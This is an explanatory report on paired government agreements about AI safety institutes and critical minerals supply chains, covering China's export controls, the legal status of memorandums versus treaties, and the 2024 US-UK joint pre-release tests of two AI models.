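# Bilateral government agreements on AI safety and critical supply chains

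## What these agreements cover and why AI safety and minerals appear together

Since 2024, and at a much faster pace since 2025, pairs of governments have signed agreements on two subjects with no obvious connection: testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and supplying the minerals used in chips, magnets and weapons. Most are memorandums of understanding (MoUs), which record what governments intend to do together and are normally not legally binding. Many of the agreements came out of trade negotiations. In March 2026, Australia and Canada announced an AI safety memorandum and closer cooperation on minerals on the same day, which raises the question of whether the two were connected.

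### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its staff give a model tasks to find out whether it could, for instance, help someone attack a computer network, and they try to get past its safeguards. They also work on testing methods, since two teams that test the same model in different ways can reach different answers. Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025, as the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada also has an institute. Australia's was still being set up on 25 May 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). By then, Australia had signed agreements on the institute's work with both Canada and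 Britain.

### Which minerals AI hardware needs

Critical minerals are minerals that a government lists as economically or militarily essential and at risk of supply disruption. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) reports, for example, that the British Geological Survey scored 82 materials on those two counts and classed 34 as critical. Gallium, germanium and the rare earths come up most often in connection with AI.

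The processors that run AI models are made of silicon. Gallium is used in more specialised chips and lasers, made from gallium arsenide or gallium nitride, which go into high-performance computers and telecommunications equipment, among other products. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Schnebele, 2026), attributes 73% of American gallium consumption to integrated circuits and most of the rest to lasers, light-emitting diodes and similar devices. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that the largest use of germanium in the United States is in the glass of the optical fibres that carry data, and that chipmakers also use a germanium gas. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists another use for both metals in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

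Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used mainly in powerful permanent magnets. They are used in the cooling fans of data centres, according to an IMF (2025) article, and in the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips, according to Caixin Global (2025).

The quantities are small. American companies imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. AI is also not the main use for most of these materials. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) reported an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres could use a little over 10% of today's gallium supply by 2030. Cars, wind turbines and weapons also need rare-earth magnets, so governments would worry about rare earths even without AI.

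### Why China's refineries matter more than its mines

China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, or 69%, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). Its share rises further along the supply chain. For the rare earths used in magnets, the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026) puts China's share at around 60% of mining, over 90% of refining and almost 95% of finished magnets. Twenty years ago, China made about half of the magnets. Schnebele puts its share of primary gallium at 99%, and Wachtmeister puts its share of refined germanium at 92%, although Tolcin warns that few germanium producers publish their output and the available estimates are hard to verify.

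Geology explains little of this. China holds 20% to 52% of world reserves, depending on the mineral, for those in the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), far below its share of production. Canada has 830,000 tonnes of rare earth reserves but mined none in 2025.

Other countries mostly lack processing capacity. Gallium and germanium are by-products of processing other ores. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average 50 parts of gallium per million, and a country gets gallium only if it refines bauxite (or smelts zinc) and then recovers the traces. Production therefore depends on heavy industry, which has shifted towards China. The IEA calculates that China's share of capacity for copper smelting, another source of by-product metals, rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. Rare earths are hard to process because separating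 them from one another is technically complex. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) explains that many of the ores also contain uranium or thorium, which few countries have the facilities to handle safely.

According to the IEA, a refinery outside the dominant supplier country also costs 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one or two specialised companies sell the equipment for refining gallium to the highest purity. New mines do not help much if their ore still has to be refined in China. By 2035, existing and announced projects outside China would meet about half of the rest of the world's demand for mined magnet rare earths, a quarter of its demand for refined ones, and less than a fifth of its demand for magnets. However, China's share of rare earth refining fell slightly in 2025, after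 new American projects opened and Malaysia raised its output.

### How China has restricted exports

China's hold on these metals became a diplomatic matter in 2010, during a dispute with Japan. Wong and Jennings's *China and Japan aren’t talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* traces the dispute to a collision between a Chinese trawler and Japanese patrol boats. China also ran a general system of export quotas and duties on rare earths, which the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. According to the USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a panel and then the Appellate Body ruled against China in 2014, and China had until May 2015 to comply.

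Unlike the earlier restrictions, those introduced since 2023 rest on China's Export Control Law of 2020, cite national security, and mostly require exporters to apply for a licence. The dates below come from Wachtmeister and from *China's Export Controls on Critical Raw Materials, Including Rare Earths* (Risse, Angeles and Asikainen, 2025).

| Date | China's restriction | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
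| 2010 | Two-month halt to rare earth sales to Japan | Japan detained the trawler's captain |
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines (October 2022), with Dutch and Japanese controls from March 2023 |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Tighter US chip controls, three days earlier |
| December 2023 | Ban on exporting magnet-making technology | No single trigger |
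| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single trigger |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | A further US chip package, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum | A 10% US tariff, the same day |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | A further 34% US tariff, two days earlier |
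| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for processing equipment and for some foreign-made goods | Preparations for a meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi |

Wachtmeister sees China's 2023 and 2024 controls mainly as a response to American restrictions on semiconductors, and those of 2025 as a weapon in the wider tariff war. The dates fit this reading well. On this reading, AI and minerals are linked because Washington limited China's access to the chips that train AI models, and Beijing responded by limiting access to metals that chipmakers use.

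The October 2025 rules went furthest. Under China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company anywhere in the world would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, magnet-bearing components and chipmaking materials if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips and for AI research "with potential military uses". In November, China suspended the October measures for a year as part of a truce with the United States. It also lifted the gallium ban for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

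The damage was uneven. After April, several carmakers temporarily cut production or closed plants because they could not get magnets. China exported almost no unwrought gallium throughout 2025, and Wachtmeister found European prices up by 365%. The IEA estimates that if China fully enforced the October rules, up to $6.5 trillion of annual output outside China would be at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that contain the metals, not a forecast of losses.

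### What governments promise each other, and why

The promises in these agreements fall into four kinds: AI safety research, minerals, supply-chain resilience, and the protection of technology and investment.

When two governments promise to cooperate on AI safety research, their institutes share findings, test models together and lend each other staff. Both governments want to know what the newest models can do without funding all the testing themselves. They also want to measure in the same way, so that each can interpret the other's test results.

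A government's aims on minerals depend on whether it mainly produces or buys them. Buyers want supply that no rival can cut off, while producers want investors, customers and prices high enough to stay in business against cheaper Chinese metal. The tools include joint investment, offtake (a commitment to buy a share of a mine's or refinery's future output) and price floors, which are guaranteed minimum prices funded through subsidies, purchase contracts or border measures.

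Supply-chain resilience means that governments prepare for a shortage by sharing information on stocks, warning each other of trouble, and deciding in advance who helps whom. These preparations are meant to gain time, since a new mine takes about eight years to open. Stockpiling is fairly cheap. The IEA estimates that stockpiles of the 11 riskiest materials would cost all countries other than the dominant supplier a combined total of less than $900 million a year.

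Protecting technology and investment means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies, licensing exports and guarding research against theft. If a government does this alone, its technology can still leak through a partner country with looser rules, so it asks the partner to tighten them. In return, it can offer easier access to its own technology.

All four belong to what officials call economic security, which is policy meant to stop other states from using trade, investment or technology as leverage and to keep essential supplies flowing.

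### One package: Australia and Canada, March 2026

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, issued the *Australia-Canada Joint Statement* (2026) on 5 March 2026. Of its 26 numbered paragraphs, four deal with critical minerals, two with AI and six with defence and security. Others cover farm chemicals, firefighting and polar science.

The AI safety memorandum takes up one paragraph, under the heading of economic security and prosperity. It provides for the two countries' institutes to share information, work together on testing and exchange staff. The other AI paragraph is about a separate three-way partnership with India, which could include work on semiconductor manufacturing and high-performance computing.

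On minerals, the prime ministers confirmed that Australia had joined the Critical Minerals Production Alliance. Canada launched the alliance in 2025, while it chaired the G7 group of large democracies, to expand mining and processing outside the dominant supplier. The prime ministers also promised closer work between Australia's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve and Canada's Critical Minerals Sovereign Fund. Reuters' *Australia, Canada Sign New Deals on Critical Minerals* (2026) reports that Australia has set aside A$1.2 billion for the reserve to begin buying antimony, gallium and rare earths, and that Albanese told the press the reserve would align more closely with Canada's defence stockpiling regime. This differs from the link in the statement, because the fund invests in mines while the defence regime stores metal for the armed forces. The statement does not specify what either link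 would involve.

The prime ministers also confirmed that their resources ministers would meet every year, a promise made several months earlier in Natural Resources Canada's *Joint Declaration of Intent between Canada and Australia on Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2025). The declaration contains most of the detail on minerals, including possible purchases from each other's projects and investment in each other's stockpiles. It is not legally binding and commits no money.

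Two further items concern broader economic policy. Finance and industry ministers will hold regular talks on critical minerals, investment and regulation. The Australian Treasury's *Meeting with Canada’s Minister of Finance and National Revenue* (2026) calls these talks an Economic Security and Prosperity Ministerial. The two governments will also prioritise negotiating an update of their tax treaty, last revised in 2002, so that large pension funds in each country can invest more easily in the other's projects. New refineries lack capital, among other things, so the tax talks may help minerals projects as much as some of the paragraphs specifically about minerals, though nothing in the statement directs the investment to them.

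Technology protection is the least developed part of the statement, with little more than a plan for the industry ministers to discuss economic security. On defence, the Prime Minister of Canada instead raised the possibility of reducing export controls and sharing intellectual property between the two countries. The statement's firmest commitments are a contract for 15 million doses of influenza vaccine in the event of a pandemic and a customs agreement due to enter into force in 2026.

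### Why governments sign in pairs

Australia and Canada also belong to larger groups on both AI safety and minerals. They are founding members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes. The bilateral AI agreements seem to grow out of this network. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* traces the British institute's agreements with its counterparts to contacts in the network, and *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reports that Canada signed another such memorandum with South Korea in July 2026. A network can settle common principles, but lending staff and sharing unpublished test results require confidentiality rules, which are easier to fit to two legal systems than to ten.

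A bilateral minerals agreement can join two countries with the same interests. Most governments worried about Chinese supply are buyers, but Australia and Canada are sellers. Their 2025 declaration complains of high capital costs and of markets that overlook how hard it is for mines to meet environmental standards, which buyers would not complain about. They still differ on method. Canada's energy minister, Tim Hodgson, told Reuters that a production alliance or a buyers' club would work better than a price floor alone, while Australia has favoured price floors, according to Australian Mining's *What joining Canada’s ‘buyers’ club’ means for Australia’s critical minerals future*. If two mining countries with similar interests cannot agree on the main instrument, a group of twenty will take longer to reach agreement.

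Multilateral action can also be slow. The WTO case over rare earths succeeded, but it took more than three years from the complaint to the deadline for compliance.

The last reason is political. Carney told the Australian parliament that middle powers can "compete for favor or combine for strength". The great powers in question include the United States as well as China. *Canada, Australia look for new ways to bolster each other's economy* (Serapio, 2026) describes both countries as adjusting to President Trump's changes in trade and foreign policy, and Canada as looking for partners beyond the United States.

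The IEA judges that no single country can build a complete rare earth supply chain, and two countries that are strong in the same stage probably can't either. Neither Australia nor Canada yet produces primary gallium, though companies have announced projects in both. The scarcest parts of the chain are refineries, magnet factories, and manufacturers willing to pay more for what those plants produce. These limits are a good reason for Australia to have joined the wider alliance as well.

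### Whether the two subjects are joined in substance

Politicians in both countries present AI and minerals together. Canada's prime minister called critical minerals key to "the AI systems of the future". Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told a business forum in Vancouver in November 2026 that trusted partners need to work more closely, whether in mining or in AI. The physical connection between the two is real, and China's October 2025 notice, which includes a special review for chips and military AI, shows that Beijing sees it too.

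Critical minerals are connected to AI hardware rather than to AI safety work. An AI safety institute tests finished models. This takes computing power, but too little to noticeably affect the gallium market, and the work would be the same wherever the data centre's magnets came from.

Australia and Canada treat AI safety and critical minerals separately. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) does not mention minerals, and the minerals declaration, which lists defence, the energy transition and manufacturing as uses, does not mention AI. The joint statement covers both subjects under different headings. They have no common budget or work plan, and neither commitment is a condition of the other. The same Australian department is a party to both texts, but in Canada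 the industry department handles AI and the natural resources department handles minerals. The Treasury's account of the new economic ministerial includes critical minerals but not AI.

The two agreements were signed on separate visits. The minerals declaration was signed in Toronto at the end of October 2025. Ayres and Charlton state in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed the AI memorandum at a summit in India, although the published text names two officials as signatories. The Canberra meeting combined work that separate teams had already done into one announcement.

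Either government can leave the AI memorandum on six months' notice, and doing so would change nothing in the minerals declaration. The strongest argument for a deeper link is that both subjects require a trusted partner. A government has to trust another to share unpublished findings about dangerous AI capabilities with it, or to rely on its stockpile in a crisis, so each agreement might make the other easier to reach. That is plausible for two old allies, but the same reasoning applies equally to the radar system and the vaccines.

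## Choosing the legal form: statement, memorandum or treaty

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Australia and Canada issued a declaration of intent, a memorandum and a joint statement, and neither parliament had to vote on any of them. The two governments could have negotiated a treaty instead. The legal form determines who has to approve an agreement, whether anyone can enforce it and how easily a later government can drop it.

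### From joint statement to treaty

A joint statement records what two leaders or ministers announced, usually after a meeting, and is often unsigned. A memorandum has signatures, numbered paragraphs and usually a clause on how to withdraw. Both are normally non-binding.

In American law, an executive agreement is an international agreement that binds the United States but that the president concludes without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. The president's authority can come from the Constitution or from Congress. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) includes cases where Congress has authorised an agreement only by implication. Outside American law, an executive agreement is a treaty, and the partner country may need its parliament's approval.

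| Form | Who signs | Does a legislature vote? | Can a government enforce it? | How fast it starts and ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Leaders or ministers, if anyone | No | No | Days to write; lapses when both sides lose interest |
| Memorandum | A leader, minister or senior official | No | Not in law | Weeks or months to write; ends on written notice |
| Executive agreement (US) | The president or an authorised official | Usually not in Congress; sometimes in the partner's parliament | Yes, under international law | Often months; ends on the terms it contains |
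| Treaty (US sense) | The president or an authorised official | Yes, two-thirds of the senators present | Yes, under international law | Often years; ends on the terms it contains |

Enforcement is limited even for a treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, so the usual remedy for a breach is for the other government to stop performing its own obligations.

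The United States has moved steadily towards weaker forms of agreement. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) describe how the Senate treaty process has declined for decades, with executive agreements replacing it and non-binding agreements now increasingly overshadowing both. The study draws on two databases with a total of more than 3,000 American non-binding agreements.

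An agreement's title is a poor guide to its legal form. The United States and Australia called their minerals text a "framework", and the US government calls its technology memorandums "deals". Its official record lists the memorandum with Sweden as a *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026).

### How to tell whether a text is binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. Lawyers generally read that phrase as requiring that the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

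Courts judge whether governments intended to be bound mainly by the wording of the text. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later insisted that he had never meant to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were binding anyway, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. In 1978 the same court had accepted that a press communiqué could be a treaty, but found that the wording of one issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers did not commit their countries to bring their dispute to court.

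Registration is weaker evidence of whether a text is binding. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, and a government cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Registering a text therefore suggests that at least one government considers it binding. Failing to register it proves little, since the International Court of Justice held in the Qatar case that late or missing registration does not make an agreement invalid.

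The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is now working on the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. Its special rapporteur addressed the subject in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025). By June 2026 a drafting committee had recommended five draft conclusions to the full Commission, according to the committee's chair (Fife, 2026). The legal research centre ICLRC explains that the work aims to help governments tell the two kinds of text apart, not to make non-binding texts binding. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that works on international law, describes the difficulty as gaining legal certainty without losing flexibility.

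The International Law Commission has also taken up the question of whether non-binding texts can have legal effects, and at least one such text has had them. In 1992 an arbitral tribunal used a US-UK memorandum on airport charges at Heathrow to interpret the two countries' air services treaty, although it found that the memorandum created no rights of its own.

### The closing clauses of the US-UK technology deal

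The Technology Prosperity Deals are non-binding memorandums between the United States and its partners. President Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the first at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) promised "wins for the American people", but the text of the deal, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, is more cautiously worded.

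The memorandum between the United States and the United Kingdom calls the two governments "Participants", where a treaty would normally call them "Parties". It says they have reached "understandings", where treaty parties would "agree". Nearly every promise uses the verb "intend", so a government that does not follow through has broken no rule. The partnership between the American and British AI institutes, for example, appears in a list of areas that the cooperation is "intended to include". The few items with dates, such as ending all dependence on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028, are also worded as intentions.

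Unusually, the memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade arrangement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. It sets no date, does not define substantive progress and provides no procedure for deciding whether there has been any. Signing the memorandum therefore did not bring it into effect, and the two governments could disagree about whether it had taken effect. The United States later suspended the deal in a trade dispute.

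Both delivery deadlines depend on this clause because they run from the day the memorandum becomes operative. The governments intend to convene a ministerial working group within six months of that day, and to review progress within twelve months of it and every year afterwards.

A government leaves by giving written notice. The two governments then agree on an end date, and if they cannot, the memorandum is "expected" to end 180 days after the notice is delivered. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a binding arms control treaty that the United States left in 2019, has a similar notice period of six months. The important difference is that treaty obligations continue throughout the notice period, whereas a Participant in the memorandum can stop cooperating as soon as the period begins.

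The memorandum's paragraph on legal status states that it creates no binding obligations and is not intended to create any, which directly addresses the test in the Vienna Convention. The memorandum also leaves existing agreements unchanged and keeps all cooperation within existing national law. It commits neither government to spend money, although an earlier section mentions joint funding for research. American law would have required something similar anyway, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

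### The deals with Sweden and Finland

The two foreign ministers signed Sweden's version in May 2026, around a NATO meeting in Helsingborg, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and the USA Sign Technology Cooperation Agreement*. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026) keeps the words "Participants" and "intend", the 180 days and the provision that it commits no funds. It drops the trade condition and takes effect on the last signature. This is an improvement for Sweden because it leaves no doubt about whether the memorandum has begun, though Washington could still give notice during a trade dispute.

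Several clauses are new. Sweden's cooperation must comply with current and future European Union law, so a later EU rule on AI would take precedence over the memorandum. The text does not authorise the transfer of classified, controlled or proprietary information, and it leaves intellectual property to separate arrangements. A joint committee will oversee the work, but the governments left its membership, procedures and meeting schedule to be decided later.

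US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Finnish foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, signed a Technology Prosperity Deal and a Critical Minerals Framework in Washington on 29 October 2026, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. Both are non-binding and neither commits money. The technology deal covers joint support for AI exports to other countries, 5G and 6G research, quantum computing, and undersea cables across the Arctic. The minerals framework is meant to make supply chains more resilient and improve conditions for American investment in Finnish processing and refining. It also promotes joint research by companies on reusing minerals.

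The closing terms of the Finnish technology deal resemble those of Sweden's. EconoTimes' *U.S. and Finland Set Technology Prosperity Deal With No Spending Pledge* (2026) reports that the deal takes effect on the last signature, requires 180 days' notice and has a joint committee. The committee can also draw on the two countries' 1995 science and technology accord. The deal states an intention to invest jointly in "enabling technologies" but specifies no amount.

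The governments put technology and minerals in separate documents, as Australia and Canada had done, although Rubio called critical minerals "the foundation of tech" at the ceremony.

### How the minerals texts differ

A critical minerals framework is a non-binding text on financing, pricing and permitting for mineral projects. Trump and Albanese signed one at the White House on 20 October 2025, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Historic critical minerals framework signed by President Trump and Prime Minister Albanese* promised it would deliver a secured supply chain. The Australian Government's *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing* (2025) uses much firmer wording than the technology deals. The governments "will mobilise" support for projects, "commit" to investing in recycling, and are taking measures to provide at least $1 billion in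 financing within six months.

These deadlines run from the date of the framework, so the financing measures were due by 20 April 2026 and a ministerial meeting on investment by 18 April. No clause in the framework makes the money depend on available funds.

The framework's last paragraph nevertheless rules out rights, obligations, legal process and anything enforceable, "express or implied". Either government can leave on 30 days' notice. The disclaimer matters more here than in the US-UK technology deal, because without it a court that reasoned as in the Qatar case might well find commitments in a text with this many firm verbs. British and Australian officials often use "will" in non-binding texts and reserve "shall" for treaties, while American officials tend to prefer "intend".

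Britain's minerals memorandum of 4 February 2026 follows the Australian text closely, paragraph by paragraph, but contains weaker promises. According to the UK Government's *UK and US sign Memorandum of Understanding on critical minerals*, the two governments "intend to take measures" to finance projects, with no amount or deadline specified. All activities depend on available funds. The memorandum took effect on signature, so its ministerial meeting was due by 3 August 2026. Either government can leave on 30 days' notice.

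The minerals texts have a much shorter notice period than the technology deals, though they seem to need a longer one. Two research agencies could end a staff exchange in a month without much harm, but a refinery needs years to earn back its cost.

### Why governments keep promises they could break

*Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway's slides for the Council of Europe, lists the reasons negotiators might want a binding text. They may want the help of domestic courts or want to signal commitment. Even when legal enforcement is unlikely, breaking a binding agreement can damage a government's reputation and lead its partner to retaliate. The risks to reputation and of retaliation do not depend entirely on law. A government that ignores a memorandum can also lose its partner's trust, or the partner may stop sharing test results.

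Reputation can enforce an agreement only if outsiders can tell when a government has failed to keep it. They can check whether two governments arranged $1 billion of financing in six months, but not easily whether a partnership has "advanced". Raustiala (2017), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats an agreement's legal form, the depth of its obligations and its provisions for monitoring as separate variables. A non-binding text can therefore contain precise promises and regular reviews, while a binding treaty can contain almost no obligations.

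The American minerals agreements fit this pattern. Gray (2026), in *Trump Administration Critical Minerals Partnerships*, sorts eighteen of them into four tiers and finds those with Australia and Japan the most advanced in practice, with cabinet-led groups and fixed meeting dates. Neither framework is binding. Gray calls their six-month financing milestones "mandatory", but the Australian text does not support that word. The ranking does not prove that detailed drafting leads to delivery, because the United States may have written more detail into its agreements with close allies that already had projects ready.

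Domestic politics adds pressure to carry out an agreement. A leader who signs in front of cameras gives opponents a commitment to judge them by, and the companies named in an announcement will lobby for their projects. Rubio made such a commitment when the United States and the European Union signed a minerals memorandum in April 2026. *САЩ и ЕС подписаха меморандум за редките метали*, a report by Bulgaria's public broadcaster, BNT, says he promised that it would be more than a piece of paper. After an election, however, a new government may gain politically from abandoning its predecessor's signature project.

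Governments that deal with each other regularly have another reason to keep small promises, because they will want something from the same partner later. The Swedish technology deal builds on a 2006 science agreement, and the Finnish one builds on the 1995 accord. This incentive is probably weaker for the larger country in an unequal pair. Finland would find it harder to replace the United States as a partner than the United States would to replace Finland.

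### The case for non-binding texts, and the case against

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a non-binding text. By Gray's count, the United States concluded eleven minerals agreements at or around a single ministerial meeting in February 2026, which is hard to imagine if each had needed a Senate vote. However, a binding text can also be quick when both sides want it badly enough. The United States and Ukraine signed an agreement on a reconstruction investment fund, financed partly from natural resources, on 30 April 2025, and the Ukrainian parliament ratified it eight days later. Signing quickly can also postpone the hard decisions. Sweden and the United States still had to design their joint committee after signing, and *The Art of the (critical minerals) Deal*, by law firm lawyers (MacGregor, Stanton and colleagues, 2025), found only hints in the Australian framework of how the governments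 would carry out its measures.

Flexibility matters more in agreements on AI than in those on minerals, because the models that the British and American AI institutes test change every few months. The two governments can change any part of the US-UK technology deal by a written decision. A treaty can allow similar flexibility by leaving technical details to an annex or a committee, but negotiators then have to decide in advance which parts may change.

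Avoiding ratification saves time and removes the risk that legislators vote the agreement down, but legislators who never voted for an agreement have less reason to fund or defend it later. This is a serious weakness if the agreement depends on a decade of public money for refineries, though it hardly matters for a low-cost staff exchange between two AI institutes.

Critics of non-binding texts worry most that governments can leave them easily. A company planning a mine years ahead can hardly rely on a text that either government can end in 30 days, but it does not have to, because a signed loan or purchase contract is binding on its own terms and would normally survive the memorandum. Treaties are not permanent either, as the American withdrawal in 2019 showed. The objection is stronger for promises that never become contracts, such as a promise to consult a partner before restricting exports.

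Lack of scrutiny is the more serious problem. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification, but these rules do not cover memorandums. In the United States, Bradley and colleagues found that the executive branch had not systematically reported non-binding agreements to Congress or disclosed them to the public. Congress passed a law in December 2022 requiring reports on the more significant agreements, but Bradley and colleagues consider it a partial remedy with substantial gaps.

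Defenders can reply that a text with no legal force and no money leaves the legislature in control of spending and legislation. Governments also published the US-UK and US-Australia texts, and the minerals memorandum with Britain appeared the day after it was signed. This reply is stronger on spending than on policy. The US-UK technology deal sets a two-year target for reviewing nuclear reactor designs, and the Australian framework includes a promise to "accelerate, streamline, or deregulate" mining permits. Regulators can act on such promises under their existing powers, without a legislative vote on the agreement. Publishing every text and sending it to a parliamentary committee would answer much of this objection and take governments only a few weeks.

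### Clauses to look for in a new text

| Clause | What to check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Names and verbs | "Parties" that "shall" act, or "Participants" that "intend" to | The US-Australia framework mixes "Participants" with "will" and "commit" |
| Legal status | An express statement that the text is not binding | All the US texts compared here |
| Start | Signature, a fixed date or an outside condition | Signature for Sweden; progress on trade for the US-UK technology deal |
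| Deadlines | Whether they run from a known date | Known for the US-Australia framework; unknown for the US-UK technology deal at signing |
| Money | An amount, silence, or a refusal to commit funds | At least $1 billion for Australia; "subject to the availability of funds" in the UK minerals memorandum |
| Exit | Length of notice, and whether work must continue during it | 30 days for minerals with Australia and Britain; 180 days for the technology deals |
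| Oversight | A named body with a leader and a meeting date | A group under two ministers for Australia; a committee still to be designed for Sweden |
| Information | Whether officials may share secret or commercial material | The Swedish deal authorises no such transfer |

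## Setting up joint work between AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the terms. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together and "explore" staff exchanges. They would share information across all their work, as far as national law and their contracts allowed. The contracts matter because an institute depends on the developer for what it knows about an unreleased model, and its agreement with the developer may restrict what it can share.

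### The joint tests of 2024

By the end of the year the institutes had gone beyond their promise of one test on a public model by testing two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the same areas except safeguards.

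In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools in a virtual computer to attempt a task step by step until it succeeded or reached a limit. For cyber attacks, the American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 problems from public hacking competitions. The British institute used 47 tasks, including 32 that experts had written privately, partly to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. A model passed a cyber task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. For machine learning, the American institute asked the model to improve existing programs, scoring no improvement as 0% and the best human result as 100%.

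| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, American institute | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, British institute, easiest tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, British institute, next level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Machine learning, American institute | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, British institute | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
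| General reasoning, British institute | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes' cyber results conflicted both times. The British institute found that the upgraded Claude did better than the best comparison model, while the American institute found that it did slightly worse. With o1, the American institute saw a clear improvement, while the British institute saw a decline on its easiest tasks.

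The disagreement over Claude is smaller than it looks. On the American test, the scores of 32.5% and 35% represent 13 and 14 problems out of 40. On the easiest level of the British test, Claude led by about two tasks out of 29. The institutes also used different comparison models, since only the American cyber results include o1-preview.

The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and both institutes had to adapt their software to it. UK AISI had developed its set-up for the software and reasoning tests on other models and did little to adapt it beyond fixing serious errors, so o1's low score in software engineering may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the set-up. Both institutes acknowledge that a version better adapted to tools might have done better on many of the tests.

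Even a single institute can get different results from the same model. The American institute scored the upgraded Claude at 57% on the machine learning tasks in the first report and 49% in the second, after doubling the number of attempts and allowing more steps in each. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. Either way, an eight-point change within one institute suggests that small gaps between two institutes don't mean much.

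In biology, the American institute gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Claude did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings on Claude, and the o1 report includes only the American institute's biology results.

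MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reasonably puts "joint" in quotation marks, because the institutes ran separate but complementary tests. Neither institute published a rerun of the other's tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement between their results came from the tasks and how much from the way each institute ran them. The exercise showed that a model's rank depends on who tests it, which a reader of only one institute's results could easily have missed.

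### What two institutes have to settle first

Companies decide whether an institute can test their models, usually through a voluntary agreement with each institute separately, and a memorandum between governments doesn't replace that agreement. According to MeriTalk, the American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The first joint test followed within about two months, although the governments had signed their memorandum in April. Two institutes planning joint work therefore need to check that each has its own agreement with the developer, or that one institute's agreement allows sharing with the other. They also need to ask for the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on or off, and enough time to test it. In the 2024 joint tests, the institutes had only a limited period before each release, and they warned that users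 would probably find ways to make the models do more.

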